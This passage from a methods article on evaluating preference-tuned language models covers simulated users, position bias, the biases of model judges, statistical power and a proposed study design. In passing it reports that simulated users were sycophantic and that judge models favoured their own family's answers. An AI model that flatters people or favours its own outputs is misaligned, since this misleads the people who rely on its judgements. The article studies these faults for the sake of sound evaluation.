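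Naming the model with personalised tuning as every participant's favourite would be right about a third of the time, roughly as often as GPT-4o was after its own conversations. Ranking the four models in their overall human order for every participant would score a τ of about 0.18, judging by the win rates in PRISM-X. Giving the same answer for everyone in this way requires already knowing the human result, but it shows how little the simulated conversations revealed about each person's taste.

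Giving GPT-4o the participant's real opening message didn't help. The favourites still matched in about 32% of trials, and GPT-4o now put the prompted model above the generic one.

### Choosing by position

The order in which the models appeared affected GPT-4o's rankings much more than people's. People ranked the model in the last position best in 28.6% of trials, slightly more than the 25% expected by chance. When GPT-4o read the human conversations, it ranked the first model best in 33.8% of trials and the last in 15.0%. After its own conversations, the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%.

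Random ordering keeps this bias from favouring any one model, but choices made by position still add noise. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from four families of open models reversed their verdicts in 55.4% of pairs when the two answers changed places. Those judges were fairly old models, and newer ones may be more consistent. Suppose a judge decides by position half the time and researchers average over both orders. A tuned model with true win rates of 62% on familiar subjects and 54% on unfamiliar ones would then appear to win 56% and 52% of the time, so a loss of eight points would look like a loss of four.

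### Conversations that simulated users don't start

In PRISM-X, real people but not simulated users talked about abortion, Israel and Palestine, immigration to Britain, and the assassination of Charlie Kirk, which happened after GPT-4o's training data ended. The simulated users tended to discuss general policy debates, such as universal basic income and remote work. Their conversations were also less varied than the human ones, and the gap was largest in the emotional domain, where the human conversations varied most.

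The simulated users also wrote differently from people. On a ten-point scale, their messages scored 2.27 for naturalness, compared with 7.28 for people's, and 3.41 for sycophancy, compared with 1.18. The tested models responded with more specific answers and clearer positions than they gave people, so the simulation changed the behaviour it was supposed to measure.

Simulated users are a particular problem in a test of unfamiliar prompts because they tend to pick typical subjects, which the tested models' training is also likely to cover well. They mostly leave out the odd, very specific or painful conversations where a tuned model seems most likely to fail. Researchers can check simulated votes on familiar subjects against human votes they already have, but they have none for new subjects, and collecting enough would amount to running the human experiment.

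GPT-4o's own conversations agreed with people slightly more in the emotional domain than in unguided conversation, with a τ of about 0.14 against 0.06. Both figures are low, but they don't suggest that its judgement was especially bad on feelings. The narrow range of conversations is the more serious weakness.

Newer simulators have some of the same faults. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of them with 451 people on tasks completed with an AI agent's help. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with real people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback.

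Better information about the user can improve simulators. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), profiles of what users knew and how they wrote raised the simulators' correlation with human judgements from 0.61 to 0.77, at less than 3% of the cost of a human evaluation. But the tasks were mathematics tutoring and document writing, where it is easier to tell whether the assistant helped than in a conversation about grief.

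Researchers can also test a model with several simulators, which could reveal that it has learned to do well with only one of them. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes assistants trained with different simulated users and then tested with people. Testing each assistant on simulators it hadn't trained with reproduced the generalisation gap that appeared with people. Kirk and colleagues recommend randomising the order of the models, starting some conversations from current news, and calibrating simulated users to match how people write. With these precautions, simulation is a reasonable way to find faults before a human experiment.

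### Predicting what a person wants to hear

A model judge has to predict which reply a person would prefer. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed et al., 2026) tested this on 200 real conversations. Eleven American adults talked to older assistant models about assigned topics, from hobbies to debt and breakups. After each conversation, they reviewed it turn by turn and recorded how they would have liked the model to behave. The same model then used that information to write a second reply, and the participant drafted an ideal reply and compared it with the model's two.

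Eleven newer models had to predict these preferences. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, getting 64.6% of the pairwise comparisons right, against 50% by chance. Five of the eleven had a negative average rank correlation with the participants. The correlation was between −0.12 and −0.14 for GPT-5.4, Qwen 2.5 72B and Grok 4, and barely below zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The negative figures may partly reflect the design of the test. One of the three replies was the participant's own draft, which the participant had reason to like. A judge that favours polished, machine-written prose would tend to rank that draft last. That would be a different fault from misreading someone's feelings, and a test between two models' replies might not reveal it.

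The task is also hard for people. Three annotators tried to predict the participants' choices in seven of the conversations, and their accuracy ranged from 50% to 72%. An outsider may not have enough information to predict these choices. Giving the models the participant's mood and psychological profile didn't improve most models' overall scores.

Doing well at an easier task doesn't guarantee that a model will rank replies well either. All the models were right 77% to 83% of the time when they answered yes-or-no questions about what the participant wanted, such as whether the reply should ask a follow-up question. But the two Opus models, which were best at ranking replies, were the worst at these questions. Researchers therefore need to check a model judge on the kind of choice it will make.

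The models were also worse at identifying the emotions of participants with a mental health diagnosis. The models' average score was 0.202 for these participants and 0.310 for the others, and all eleven models showed the gap. Only five participants had a diagnosis, so the gap may be a different size in a larger group. Still, an average over all users could hide poor judgement about some of the people who most need a good reply.

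### Judges with different priorities

On contested subjects, two judges can agree on how two answers differ and still disagree on which is better. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 model judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 qualities such as clarity and detail. When two judges picked different winners, they agreed 85.9% of the time on which response had more of a given quality. In one pair of home-workout plans, all 19 judges in the analysis rated the second as more specific, but they split 8 to 11 on which plan was better.

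The judges weighted the qualities differently; Gemma-3-27B, for example, put more weight on empathy than on correctness. If tuning makes a model warmer and less accurate, that judge may give it a larger advantage on emotional topics than a judge with the opposite weighting would. Learning new weights from human verdicts raised the judges' average agreement with those verdicts and other reference labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. Only a few hundred labels per dataset gave much of the benefit, but for an unfamiliar subject the labels would have to come from people discussing that subject.

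Judges' ratings also match those of some groups of people more closely than others. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open models' ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness with those of 971 annotators. When the models weren't told whose view to take, their ratings were closest to those of white and college-educated annotators. Telling a model to judge as a member of a minority group tended to move its ratings further from that group's actual ratings, most of all for offensiveness.

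One of the texts is a rude comment about men who make laws about women's bodies. Two of the four women who rated it found it not offensive at all, one gave it the middle rating and one found it very offensive. Llama 70B, told to answer as a woman, gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84%. Four people are a tiny sample, but the example shows how a judge can present a divided group as nearly unanimous. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar skew in legal judgements about what is reasonable, with models' answers closer to those of older, white, male and more educated respondents.

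For political answers, where the judge places the centre also matters. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three judges scored a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced answer, with positive numbers for the left. The average scores were 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5, respectively. This put the balanced answer left of centre, and the right-leaning answer was more than twice as far from the balanced one as the left-leaning answer was. Some of this may be due to the texts themselves, since there was only one answer of each kind.

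Judges even disagree about whether a model has answered. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to label the same answers and excluded those they labeled differently. On a harmless control question about pizza, the DeepSeek model's refusal rate was 90% among the remaining answers but 18% when GPT-5.5 was the only judge. The two judges disagreed about whether a joking reply counts as giving an opinion.

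### When model judges do well

Some studies report more favourable results. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) tested judges on 30 answers about disputed history. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judges' majority verdict agreed with the human majority at 0.724, while the human raters agreed with one another at 0.560. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) found that models were less certain on questions where human annotators were more divided, as a good judge should be.

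But a judge can match the majority more easily than it can match an individual. Suppose 82% of people prefer one answer and 18% the other. Two people chosen at random will agree about 70% of the time, while a judge that always picks the popular answer will agree with the majority every time. The judge can therefore look more reliable than people even if it captures nothing about why they disagree. When opinion is split evenly, there is no majority to match, and a confident verdict will be wrong for about half of the users. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) makes the related objection that model judges agree with one another more than people do and can hide meaningful disagreement on contested tasks.

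Full agreement among human raters is uncommon. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. The model judge was most accurate where the people agreed most. On political stance, *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.626 between a panel of three judges and three human raters, in the condition where the judges agreed least with one another. That correlation is enough to show a general direction but leaves a lot of room for error on single answers.

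A fairer check is to leave out one human annotator at a time and compare how closely the judge and that annotator each agree with the other annotators. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) applied this check to judgements of arguments on one topic, with 288 participants, and the model did at least as well as the omitted annotator 84.1% of the time. Researchers would need to repeat the check on each kind of subject before using such a judge in a test of unfamiliar subjects, because a judge that is accurate on familiar prompts but poor on unfamiliar ones will distort the measured change in advantage even if its average accuracy is high.

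*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of answers about international conflicts, used three other useful checks. A second judge from another model family rescored the answers, both judges rescored some of them with the countries' names hidden, and two people rated 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores. The study's conclusions held up. Using a judge from a different family also guards against favouritism, since each of the four families that Awuni and colleagues tested favoured its own answers by 3 to 8 percentage points.

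### How many people the test needs

Human judges remove these problems, but small changes are still hard to detect, as they were in PRISM-X. One can work out how small from the published intervals. For being ranked best, personalised tuning's emotional factor had a 95% interval of 0.68 to 1.20. On a logarithmic scale, such an interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so

$$SE = \frac{\ln 1.20 - \ln 0.68}{2 \times 1.96} \approx 0.145$$

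Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of getting a significant result if the effect is real. This requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance test, plus 0.84 to raise the chance of a significant result from 50% to 80%). With a standard error of 0.145, that is $2.8 \times 0.145 \approx 0.41$, which would multiply the tuned model's odds of winning by $e^{-0.41}$, or about 0.67. For PRISM-X to have 80% power, the tuned model's win rate against the generic model would have to fall from about 64% to 54%.

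A smaller loss could easily matter to a developer. If the true factor were 0.80, the win rate would fall to 58%, and PRISM-X had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting that. The standard error would have to shrink to $0.223/2.8 \approx 0.080$, where 0.223 is the size of $\ln 0.80$. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, the number of participants has to grow by

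$$\left(\frac{0.145}{0.080}\right)^2 \approx 3.3$$

which takes it from 530 to roughly 1,750 if nothing else in the design changes. PRISM-X paid £12 an hour for sessions averaging 52 minutes, so payments to participants would come to about £18,000. The harder problem is that PRISM had only 1,500 participants to begin with. Personalised tuning needs judges who supplied training data, so this test would require a larger dataset. Pooled tuning doesn't, and new judges would also show whether the advantage extends beyond the people whose preferences trained the model.

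If two of each participant's four trials, rather than one, were on unfamiliar subjects, the same precision would take about a quarter fewer people, or roughly 1,300. This assumes that trials are about equally noisy and independent.

However, more participants can't make up for too few topics. Suppose the true change in advantage varies between unfamiliar topics with a standard deviation of 0.2 in log-odds. A test with one topic can't estimate the average change across such topics with a standard error below 0.2, however many people take part. This lower limit falls to about 0.07 with eight topics and 0.05 with sixteen. The figure of 0.2 is invented, because nobody has measured the variation, but any real variation between topics would set a limit that more participants can't reduce.

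### Testing whether an advantage held

An equivalence test is the formal way to show that an advantage stayed practically the same. Researchers decide in advance what range of changes is too small to matter, since otherwise they could pick a range just wide enough for their result. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a change below that range and one to rule out a change above it. At the usual 5% level, both tests succeed if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely inside the range.

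With the margin of 0.80 to 1.25 used earlier, PRISM-X would have failed even if its estimate for personalised tuning had been exactly 1, because the 90% interval would have run from about 0.79 to 1.27. If the true factor is 1, the same design needs about 1,900 participants for an 80% chance of passing. If the true factor is 0.90, it needs about 5,000, because 0.90 is closer to the lower limit.

Developers who don't mind an increase in the advantage can test only the lower limit. This non-inferiority test needs about 1,400 people if the true factor is 1. The lower limit should be based on a judgement about users, such as how far the win rate would have to fall for the cheaper prompted model to be the better choice.

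### A test, step by step

The following design would address the main weaknesses of the experiments so far.

1. **Document the training prompts.** List the prompts used for preference tuning, for earlier stages where these are known, and for writing the baseline's prompt. Search them for close matches to the planned test subjects. If the starting model's developer keeps its data secret, state that a subject is unfamiliar only to the added data.

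2. **Hold out several topics.** Remove each topic completely before training, including questions that discuss it in other words. Ideally, train two tuned models on equal amounts of data, each with a different half of the topics removed. Every topic is then familiar to one model and unfamiliar to the other, so an easy or difficult topic can't pass for an effect of familiarity.

3. **Cross sensitivity with familiarity.** Include neutral and sensitive subjects in both halves, for example recipes and abortion in one, and home repairs and bereavement in the other. With $U = 1$ for unfamiliar subjects and $S = 1$ for sensitive ones, the regression becomes

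$$\log \text{odds}(t \text{ over } b) = \alpha + \gamma U + \delta S + \eta US$$

Unfamiliarity changes the log-odds by $\gamma$ on neutral subjects and by $\gamma + \eta$ on sensitive ones. PRISM-X could estimate only $\gamma + \eta$. Estimating $\eta$ as precisely as the average effect of unfamiliarity takes four times as many trials, so most studies should make the average effect their main result.

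4. **Match the baselines and the length of answers.** Optimise the prompted baseline as carefully as the tuned model. Match the length of answers separately for each kind of subject, because a length difference that appears only on emotional topics would look like a change in advantage.

5. **Let people write their own prompts.** Give them a subject and let them decide what to say about it, with the models unnamed and in random order as in PRISM-X. Afterwards, have people who don't know the results check which subjects actually came up, since participants can drift back to familiar ones. For distressing subjects, participants need the option to change topic or stop.

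6. **Report results by group.** Choose the groups beforehand, such as political affiliation on contested topics or recent experience of loss on bereavement. A lead of 55% could mean mild approval from everybody, or 80% in one group and 30% in another of equal size. Recruit enough people in each group to tell these apart.

7. **Estimate the change in advantage with its interval.** Publish the main comparison and the equivalence margin before collecting data. The analysis should allow for repeated answers from the same person and for differences between topics. Report the advantage on familiar and unfamiliar subjects as well as the change, so that readers can see whether a stable lead was large enough to matter.

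Model judges can score the same conversations that people score. If the two agree within every combination of familiarity and sensitivity, that would be a reason to use model judges for later versions of the model, with human checks whenever the topics change.
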